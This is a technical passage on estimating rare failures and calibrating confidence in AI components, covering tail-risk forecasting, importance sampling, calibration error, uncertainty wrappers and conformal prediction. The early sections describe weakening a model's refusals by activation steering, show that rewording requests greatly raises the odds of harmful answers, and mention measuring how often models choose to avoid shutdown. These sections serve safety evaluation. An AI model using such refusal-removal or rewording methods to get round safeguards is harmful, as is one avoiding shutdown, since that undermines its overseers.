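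Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single step. But a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key word anywhere in the text. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much larger and so easier to forecast. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. The average error for the riskiest instructions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve.

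The total risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The line's forecasts of total risk were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, and the log-normal curve's by 2.5.

These forecasts all assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some support for this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, the line is straight far enough out. The theory does not guarantee that the scores are of the Gumbel type, or that the ten highest of 1,000 are far enough out. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. The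 forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as in the evaluation, but people trying to break the safeguards have no reason to do so.

### Measuring each query's risk with an unsafe copy

Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of ordinary answers per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this number with importance sampling. They first showed why one answer per query is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

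To see harmful answers more often, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by *activation steering*. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction that separates the two, and partly removed it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They then sampled answers from this copy and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If the copy differs too much from the original, it writes answers that the original almost never would, and the weights become very uneven. They therefore used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the steering, the share of the original model to mix in, and the point in each answer at which the original takes over.

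The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per query and left out queries for which none was harmful. It therefore cannot confirm the method's much smaller estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on another language model to classify answers as harmful or harmless. Importance sampling does not correct misclassifications, so harmless answers flagged as harmful inflate the estimate, as they do with ordinary sampling.

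Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest wording raised it from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for other wordings of the same request.

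They used the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among new queries. If G(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − G(τ)ⁿ. This formula needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but if no evaluation query exceeded τ, it gives a probability of zero for any number of new queries. The forecasts agreed well with the results on the remaining 70% of the rewordings. However, Angell and colleagues describe a random split of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. Unless they kept the versions of each request together, nearly every "unseen" query had other versions of the same request in the evaluation, which made the test easier than forecasting for new requests.

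### Proving part of the input space safe

Proof can remove the need to test some inputs. If an assessor has proved a component correct on all demands except those in a region that makes up a share w of use, the overall failure probability is w times the failure probability inside the region. To show with 95% confidence that the overall failure probability is at most τ, the assessor needs about 3w/τ tests drawn from the region, with no failures. Ray and Thakkar work this out for a target of 1 in a billion.

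| Share of use without a proof | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | none |

The small numbers of tests depend on knowing w. To show with 95% confidence that w is at most one in a million, the assessor needs records of three million demands, none of them in the unproved region, although nobody has to judge the outputs. The 3,000 tests are only part of the evidence, and the two 95% claims together guarantee only 90% confidence unless the assessor sets a higher confidence level for them.

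Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions according to which branches of the program they follow. For each region, an automatic solver tries to prove that the program always behaves the same way. If it can't, the tool runs the program on random inputs from that region. At each step, the tool chooses proof or sampling, whichever should reduce the remaining uncertainty more for the effort required. In their example of a simple monitor, small inputs make up 99.4% of use, and one proof covers them all. Each test of the remaining inputs is then 176 times as informative as a test drawn from ordinary use.

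The table above shows calculated results, and the experimental results were more modest. In one experiment, about 520 runs with the tool were enough to establish whether a program met a required failure rate, while 200,000 runs of ordinary sampling were not. On 126 programs from a public collection, the tool calculated the exact rate for 59, while proof alone did so for 51. But its median margin of error was 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for ordinary sampling. Combining proof and sampling helps most when failures are rare and confined to a region that the solver can isolate.

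These were ordinary programs that work with whole numbers. The collection originally held 601 programs, but Ray and Thakkar excluded 158 because they used unsupported features, such as decimal arithmetic, and 147 because they exceeded the time limit. Neural networks use decimal arithmetic throughout, and verifying them can involve far more cases. In a common type of network, each unit is either switched off or passes its input on. A network of 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, about 10⁹⁰, and large language models have vastly more units. Norden and colleagues note that verifying networks of this type is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Some networks may still be easy to verify, but the time needed can grow exponentially with size.

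A proof also needs an exact definition of failure. An assessor can state that a controller must never command a speed above a limit, and may be able to prove this for a small network with a few inputs. An image classifier's task has no such definition, so there is nothing to prove about most of its inputs. At best, the assessor can prove that the classifier's answer stays the same within a small distance of a labelled image, and these neighbourhoods probably cover a negligible share of real use. Even a proof that covered half of all demands would only halve the number of tests.

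The approach is more promising for the simple, conventionally programmed safety systems around a network. Suppose a program stops the car whenever an obstacle is closer than the braking distance, and this provably prevents a collision in all but 1 in 1,000 of the situations the car meets. The network then needs testing only in the remaining situations. The proof assumes the distance measurement is correct, so situations in which the sensor is wrong count among the unproved ones.

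### Failures without milder forms

All of these methods except proof rely on more common events to find rare failures. The cross-entropy method needs some failures in its first rounds, splitting needs near misses, and extrapolation needs queries that already carry a small risk. Some failures have no such events leading up to them. A car whose detector reads a particular sticker on a lorry as open road may keep a safe distance from every other lorry, so a score based on distance gives no warning. The 2/7 error in Kim and colleagues' study was also isolated, since gpt-oss-20b handled most other fractions well. Sampling found it easily only because one input in 31 contained that value.

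Suppose instead that a language model gives a harmful answer whenever a query contains a certain phrase, that one query in 50,000 contains it, and that the phrase has no weaker variants. An evaluation of 1,000 random queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores all come from unrelated queries, and a line through them can't predict this failure even if it fits them perfectly. The phrase has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 queries after release.

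The evaluation would not distinguish this model from one without the fault. The ordinary bound remains valid, because 1,000 failure-free queries show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and the true rate is 0.002%. To show that the rate is below 0.002% without knowing where to look, an assessor would need about 150,000 random queries without a failure. An assessor who uses a faster method to claim a lower bound has to explain why a failure of this kind is unlikely, without the evidence that the skipped tests would have provided.

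## Whether a component's confidence scores match its error rate

If a component's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its answers are right, they show which answers are doubtful before anything has gone wrong. They also give the failure rate without anyone judging the outputs, because answers with an average score of 0.97 will be wrong 3% of the time.

Formally, let S be the score of the answer that the component chooses, and let C be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are calibrated if, for every score s that the component gives,

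$$P(C=1 \mid S=s) = s$$

The probability refers to demands from the operational profile, so a component can be calibrated in one use and badly calibrated in another. This definition covers only the chosen answer, which is not always enough. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. A doctor needs the 10% to be accurate too, so the paper also defines a calibration error that covers every class.

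### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Components rarely give exactly the same score twice, so testers group predictions with similar scores. The table groups 1,000 invented predictions this way.

| Scores | Predictions | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.0040 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.0070 |
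| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.0120 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.0180 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share correct against the average score, with one point per group. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here the lowest group lies above it and the other four lie below it, which means that the component is overconfident in most of its answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

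$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

The last column adds up to 0.0635, so the ECE is about 6.4 percentage points. The average score over all 1,000 predictions is 84.4%, which corresponds to an error rate of 15.6%, but the actual error rate is 21.2%.

### Why the measured error is uncertain

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. If a component is right on exactly 90% of the answers it scores 0.9, a sample of 100 such answers will usually have slightly more or fewer than 90 correct, with an average gap of about 0.024. The lowest group in the table has a gap of 0.04, which is the average gap chance alone would produce for a group with that size and score. Because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling.

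The ECE therefore depends on the number of groups. A thousand perfectly calibrated predictions with scores close to 0.9 have an average ECE of about 0.008 with one group, 0.024 with ten equal groups and 0.07 with a hundred.

Using few groups creates the opposite problem, because errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose half the predictions in a group score 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half score 0.88 and are right 80% of the time. The average score and the share correct are both 0.85, so the group shows no gap, although every score in it is off by 0.08. Kumar and colleagues prove that the grouped calibration error is never greater than the true error, and they construct a case where the grouped error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image classifier tested on 25,000 photographs, they measured an error of about 0.02 with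 15 groups, a common choice, and at least twice that with finer groups. Part of such a rise can be due to chance if the estimate doesn't correct for it.

### Corrected estimates, intervals and tests

Weather forecasters had already worked out such a correction. It uses squared gaps and subtracts from each the amount that chance would contribute on average. With $a_m$ for the share correct in group m and $s_m$ for its average score, the corrected estimate of the squared calibration error is

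$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(s_m-a_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

For the table above, the correction lowers the square root from 0.066 to 0.058. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of predictions needed for an estimate of a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of groups when the correction is used, and with the number of groups itself when it is not.

The correction removes chance error but cannot reveal gaps that cancel within a group. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the component's output. They fit a smooth curve that converts the original scores to better ones, divide the new scores into groups, and report the group's average for every prediction in it. The component can then give only a limited number of scores, so a tester can check each one directly. However, all answers within a group now look equally reliable.

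*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) develops an interval for the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual formula fails because the estimate behaves differently when the true calibration error is zero. A common alternative, the *bootstrap*, draws many new samples from the test data and measures how much the estimate varies across them. The bootstrap treats chance gaps in the original data as real, and in the paper's simulations its intervals contained the true error much less often than they should when that error was small.

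The choice of method changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. Its estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval, 3.0% to 11.3%, excluded zero and so implied that the model was miscalibrated, but the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider whose interval includes zero can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. This claim is weak because a small enough test will support it for almost any model. The new interval is also consistent with an error of 8.3%, so an assessor should look at the upper end.

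The new interval also assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with the score, which data cannot confirm. Kumar and colleagues point out that without such an assumption, nobody can measure the calibration error of a component with a continuous range of scores.

### Calibrated scores that cannot flag errors

Calibrated scores can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. A component that is right on 80% of demands and gives every answer a score of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its users can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a second component with the same accuracy gives half its answers a score of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, and is right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also zero, and it is no more reliable than the first, but its users know to check the answers that scored 0.62.

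The *Brier score* distinguishes the two. It is the average of (S − C)², so lower values are better. If q is the true probability that an answer is correct and s is the score, the expected value is

$$(s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is smallest when the component separates answers that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong. The component that always reports 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.16, and the other has 0.128. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The *log loss*, the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct answer, is also a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a useful target because a component can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting its average accuracy.

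### Recalibration by temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues made calibration a prominent topic in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which found that modern networks were often overconfident. Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, is still in wide use. A classifier calculates a number $z_k$ for each class k and converts these numbers to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by a constant T first:

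$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two classes, temperature scaling takes the T-th root of the odds, where T is the temperature. A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1, and a temperature of 2 reduces these to 7 to 1, which is a score of 0.875. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. The most probable class stays the same, so the method cannot correct wrong answers or, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, reduce accuracy.

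Sun and colleagues measured its effect on a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes.

| Method | Calibration error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 19.6% to 21.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.2% | 4.3% to 6.0% |
| Matrix scaling | 38.3% | 37.5% to 39.1% |

Temperature scaling removed about three quarters of the calibration error, but the interval shows that the remaining error is not just due to chance. *Matrix scaling*, which fits a weight for every pair of classes, made calibration much worse. It had to fit about 10,000 parameters to only about 5,000 images, so it probably adapted to chance features of those images.

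Other researchers have tried to train networks that are calibrated from the start. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026), the ECE of networks trained by different methods on two image collections ranged from 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points. After temperature scaling, it ranged from 0.5 to 1.1. Much of the apparent advantage of some training methods therefore disappears once every network gets the same quick correction. The proposed method still had a log loss about 6% below that of the strongest competing method on both collections. The ECE alone might not have revealed this difference.

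Good calibration for the top answer does not guarantee good calibration for every class. Kumar and colleagues cite two studies in which temperature scaling was better calibrated than a more flexible method for the top answer, but worse when measured class by class.

### What a language model's confidence refers to

A language model offers several possible confidence scores. Developers can read its *token probability*, the probability it assigns to the pieces of text (tokens) that make up its answer. They can also ask the model to state a percentage, or look at whether it hedges or refuses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these are not interchangeable, and that users mostly rely on stated confidence and hedging. Token probability also depends on wording, because a correct answer that the model could phrase in ten ways may have a low probability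 in each.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six open models on such questions before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The table gives the results for four of the models and the average for all six.

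| Model | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy after | ECE after, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 5.7 points | 79% | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 4.0 | 83% | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 4.3 | 73% | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 6.2 | 58% | 42.1 |
| Average of all six | 68% | 6.2 | 73% | 22.0 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The later training accounts for most of the change, and the chat format for under three points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these figures as averages over all four options of each question, but Gemma's Brier score of 0.42 would be impossible on that basis, so the figures probably cover only the chosen answers. If so, Gemma 3 (4B) assigned nearly every chosen answer a probability close to 1, and 58% of those answers were correct. The paper cites earlier research that offers possible causes.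 The reward models used in training tend to score confident responses higher, and optimising for human preferences can concentrate probability on one answer.

Asking for confidence explicitly did not help. When the researchers showed the tuned models each of the four options in turn and asked for a percentage, the average ECE was 61 points. A model that gave 85% to every option would do about as badly, since only a quarter of the options are correct. When the researchers instead asked whether the option was correct and used the probability the model gave to the word "true", the average was 29 points.

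The models were also more confident in answers presented as their own. Moving an identical answer from the user's message to the model's reply raised confidence by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers measured it. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right.

### Stated confidence or token probability

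Earlier studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its answer's token probability is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives one reason, which is that the token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Across five open models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only that text. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

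The token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.31 in both cases, but they were mostly too low after the bare question and mostly too high after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.43, but which of the two measures was better calibrated depended on the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Comparisons of the two are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify where the token probability was read.

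Kim and Kang also measured how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. An uninformative score gets 0.5. Stated confidence reached 0.70, and token probability rose from 0.57 after the bare question to 0.76 after the original prompt. The token probability from the original prompt was therefore the best of the three for finding errors, even though it was overconfident in every combination.

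Several groups have tried to train better stated confidence into models. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier-score reward to the usual reward for correct answers. If the two have equal weight, an answer with probability q of being correct and a stated confidence of s earns on average

$$q - \bigl[(s-q)^2 + q(1-q)\bigr] = q^2 - (s-q)^2$$

The model does best when it chooses the answer most likely to be correct and states that answer's probability of being correct as its confidence, so reporting confidence honestly does not require giving up accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong.

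The models may already contain the information needed for better scores. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in their internal activity that predicts accuracy with good calibration, but the confidence they state follows a different, almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the output to match the first pattern reduced calibration error in every model tested. These experiments and those of Sanz-Guerrero and of Kim and Kang do not show how well the strongest commercial models are calibrated. Users would have to measure that on their own tasks.

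### Unfamiliar inputs, subgroups and the top of the scale

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives many of its answers a score of 0.9. Six in seven of these answers come from clear weather, where 95% are right, and the rest come from fog, where 60% are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the reliability diagram shows no fault at that score. But in fog the detector is wrong four times as often as its score implies. If the car moves to a coast where half of these answers come from fog, only 77.5% of them will be right, and the score will be overconfident overall as well.

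Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new setting can correct the scores on average. Kumar and colleagues note that this needs few examples, since it adjusts only a few numbers. They leave open whether a classifier trained on one kind of digit image can stay calibrated on a very different kind without labels from it. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot show whether it has, because the same inputs and scores are compatible with many error rates. So the scores are least able to replace labels in a new environment, where an assessor would particularly want them to.

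The evidence for language models is indirect. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues that found token probabilities better calibrated than stated confidence on less common questions. In Kim and Kang's own experiments, token probabilities from the original prompt were better calibrated than those from the bare question in eight of the ten combinations where the model answered most questions correctly, and in none of the other combinations. High scores were most misleading on hard questions.

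A single temperature cannot correct a component that is overconfident in one situation and underconfident in another, because it moves all scores in the same direction. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) looks for the regions where a language model's scores are wrong and corrects each separately. Checking subgroups takes many labels. Twenty situations and ten score ranges make 200 groups, so 100 predictions in each would require 20,000 labelled examples. Even then, chance alone would typically produce a gap of two to four percentage points between a group's average score and its accuracy.

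Very high scores are hard to check for a different reason. If answers scored 0.9999 are right only 99.9% of the time, they are wrong ten times as often as the score implies, but this adds at most 0.0009 to the ECE. To show with 95% confidence that the score isn't too high, about 30,000 such answers must all be correct, and a perfectly calibrated component would pass that test only 5% of the time.

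### Uncertainty wrappers

An *uncertainty wrapper* is a separate program that estimates a component's chance of error from the circumstances, without using the component's own scores. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed it. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to build one.

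1. Choose factors that could affect the input, such as rain, darkness or distance, and a way to measure each.
2. Use labelled data to train a *decision tree*, a series of simple questions about these factors that sorts inputs into situations with similar error rates.
3. Run the component on new data that represent real use, and count its errors in each situation.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each situation, at a chosen confidence.
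5. In operation, find the situation that the current input belongs to and report its bound.

A separate check tests for inputs outside the intended use, such as whether a car designed for Germany is still in Germany. Because step 4 uses a confidence bound, a situation with little data gets a high estimated error rate. After 200 tests without an error, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is still 3.4%.

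Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested the idea on a classifier of German traffic signs. A car sees the same sign in many images as it approaches, so they took a majority vote over up to ten images, which reduced the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. Their wrapper used conditions such as rain and dirt, and also how well the answers in the series agreed. For 66% of the cases, it put the error rate at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. A user can therefore treat these answers as much more reliable than the average and be careful with the rest.

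The stated confidence is probably too high, because variations of the same sign are not independent tests. The images used to set the bounds came from 392 series, each a different set of photographs of one sign, and the researchers varied each series 28 times with simulated weather and other disturbances. If each series counted as one test, the bound at 99.9% confidence could be no lower than 1.7%, even with no errors.

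Groß and colleagues recognise this dependence when they combine estimates from successive images. They compare several ways of combining them, all with the same majority vote. The table shows how much of the Brier score comes from miscalibration, and how much of that part comes from overconfidence.

| Estimate for the series | Brier score | Miscalibration | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
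| Product of the images' error estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Highest of the images' error estimates | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | below 0.000001 |
| Wrapper that uses the whole series | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Multiplying the error estimates for successive images assumes that the errors are independent. Dirt on the lens affects every image, so the product is far too small. This method's overconfidence is more than 100 times greater than that of using the current image alone, yet its Brier score is slightly better. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe, but it can still rank a dangerously overconfident method above a cautious one if the overconfident method better separates easy cases from hard ones.

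The decision tree's estimates are easy to inspect, but Gerber and colleagues note that they may jump at a boundary, such as when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising by Brier score, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run.

Another approach, *conformal prediction*, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reports that uncertainty wrappers gave better-calibrated error estimates for single answers, while combining the two methods gave the best sets. A system can use such guarantees to decide when to withhold an answer, as the next section explains.

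A wrapper also has to identify the situation correctly. To test what happens when it doesn't, Herd and colleagues took the driving-image detector that performs poorly in foggy twilight and deliberately assigned some of its clear-day results to foggy dawns. Because the foggy record contained only 22 people, even a small share of misassigned results noticeably raised its estimated detection rate. If the list of factors omits a cause of error, such as graffiti on a sign, the wrapper gives a sign with graffiti the same bound as a clean one in the same weather.

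## Using confidence scores to decide when to abstain

A component does not have to answer every demand. When its confidence score is below a threshold, it can hand the demand to a fallback, such as a person, a slower model or an automatic stop. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. If S is the score, τ the threshold, and C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, two numbers describe the result:

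$$\text{coverage} = P(S \ge \tau), \qquad \text{error among accepted cases} = P(C=0 \mid S \ge \tau)$$

With a stricter confidence threshold, the system usually makes fewer errors but answers fewer demands. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this the fundamental trade-off.

If the confidence scores are calibrated, developers can set the threshold from the penalty for errors alone. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) analyses a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being correct then averages q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) points, which is positive exactly when q is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the component should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. But if answers scored 0.9 are right only 80%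 of the time, they lose one point each on average. Developers who don't trust the scores therefore need test data to set the threshold.

Abstaining can remove most errors. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, had two language models write 100 programs for each problem, ran them all on the same inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. The system answered only if the largest group was big enough. On a benchmark of competition-style problems, this cut the error rate of the returned programs from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold cut it to zero, and the system then answered 15.6% of the problems. The last errors to disappear came from misread instructions, which can lead many programs to the same wrong output.

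### Why the best-looking threshold is misleading

If a tester picks a threshold for its good results, an observed error rate of zero there is probably too optimistic. Suppose a component is wrong on 10% of its answers whatever their score, so that no threshold helps. A tester sorts 1,000 labelled answers by score and considers every threshold that accepts at least 100 of them. By chance, the observed error rate is lower at some thresholds than at others. The lowest is about 8% on average, but the true rate is 10% at every threshold, as the tester would find with new test data.

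The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) shows that once the threshold is fixed, the number of errors among the accepted cases follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound therefore applies. If the second set has 300 accepted answers and six are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 3.9%. The drawback is that the cases used to choose the threshold are not used to calculate the bound.

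### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses the same data to choose a threshold and to check its error rate, and corrects for the number of thresholds tested. The tester lists the thresholds beforehand and calculates a p-value for each one, which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the permitted limit. In an invented example, the limit is 5% and there are 1,000 test cases.

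| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 9 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 19 | 3.2% | 0.019 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 33 | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0.94 |

A tester who looks only at observed error would choose a threshold of 0.80. But a component with a true error rate of 5% would have an observed error this low or lower about 15% of the time.

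To be 95% confident in whichever threshold is chosen, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake equally among the five thresholds (the *Bonferroni correction*). Each p-value must then be at most 0.01, so only the thresholds 0.99 and 0.95 pass. Alternatively, the tester can start with the strictest threshold and work down, requiring a p-value of at most 0.05 each time and stopping at the first failure. This also approves 0.90, which raises coverage from 40% to 60%. It needs no further correction because a mistake can happen only if the first threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

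The order in which thresholds are tested must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and the first threshold must accept enough answers. With an error limit of 5%, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass, even if all of them are correct. If the strictest threshold is tested first and accepts only 50, the procedure stops there and approves no threshold.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a published shortcut for keeping the error among accepted answers within a set limit. The shortcut adds one imaginary error to the observed errors, then picks the loosest threshold at which the total is within the limit. In the paper's counterexample, with 25 test cases and a 20% limit, the true error among accepted answers is 20.8%, which is only slightly above the limit but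 disproves the guarantee. Loosening the threshold can lower the observed error as well as raise it, so the shortcut has several chances to find a threshold that passes by luck.

The paper's own method has a proof but accepts fewer answers than the shortcut. For one model on a set of common-sense questions, again with a 20% limit, the shortcut accepted nearly every answer, with an observed error of 16%, while the proven method accepted 78%, with an error of 8%. Learn then Test accepted more answers than the proven method in 51 of 60 comparisons.

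### Conformal prediction

A component can return a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes *conformal prediction*, a method for choosing the set so that it contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate.

1. Take n labelled cases that the component has not trained on.
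2. Give each case a score that is high when the component did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 held-out images and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.82, the component returns every class whose probability is at least 0.18. For an image with probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.15 for "sign", it returns "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

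The proof needs only *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the held-out cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution satisfy this. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to take any position from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores, if there are no ties. The returned set contains the correct answer exactly when this position is at most k, so

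$$P(\text{set contains the correct answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Ties can only raise the probability. The proof does not depend on the component's quality, but a poor component returns larger sets.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other losses, provided that they can only rise as the threshold is loosened. The share of all demands that the component accepts and gets wrong meets this condition. If there are 999 held-out cases and this share must be at most 1%, the developer can loosen the threshold as long as the component accepts no more than nine cases that it gets wrong, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. The error rate among accepted cases does not meet the condition, since it can fall as the threshold is loosened. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that for such losses the method can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount. If the component accepts only a fifth of demands,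 accepted errors on 1% of all demands amount to a 5% error rate among accepted demands.

### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

Like an overall failure rate, the conformal guarantee is an average over all demands, so it can hide poor results in one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but may be wrong for everyone under 25.

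No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, no finite sample can rule out a sudden change in behaviour at one particular input. A method that predicts a number and guarantees 95% coverage at every such input must return intervals of infinite average length. Covering every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population is hardly easier. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better than raising the overall requirement from 95% to 99.5%, which usually makes the intervals very wide. For a few groups named in advance, such as fog and clear weather, the developer can run the procedure separately on each, but each needs its own held-out cases.

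The guarantee also does not hold separately for the demands on which the component returns a single answer. Suppose a system acts when the set contains one answer and asks a person otherwise. If half of the sets contain several answers, always including the right one, and the other half contain one answer each, an overall error rate of 10% means that 20% of the single answers are wrong.

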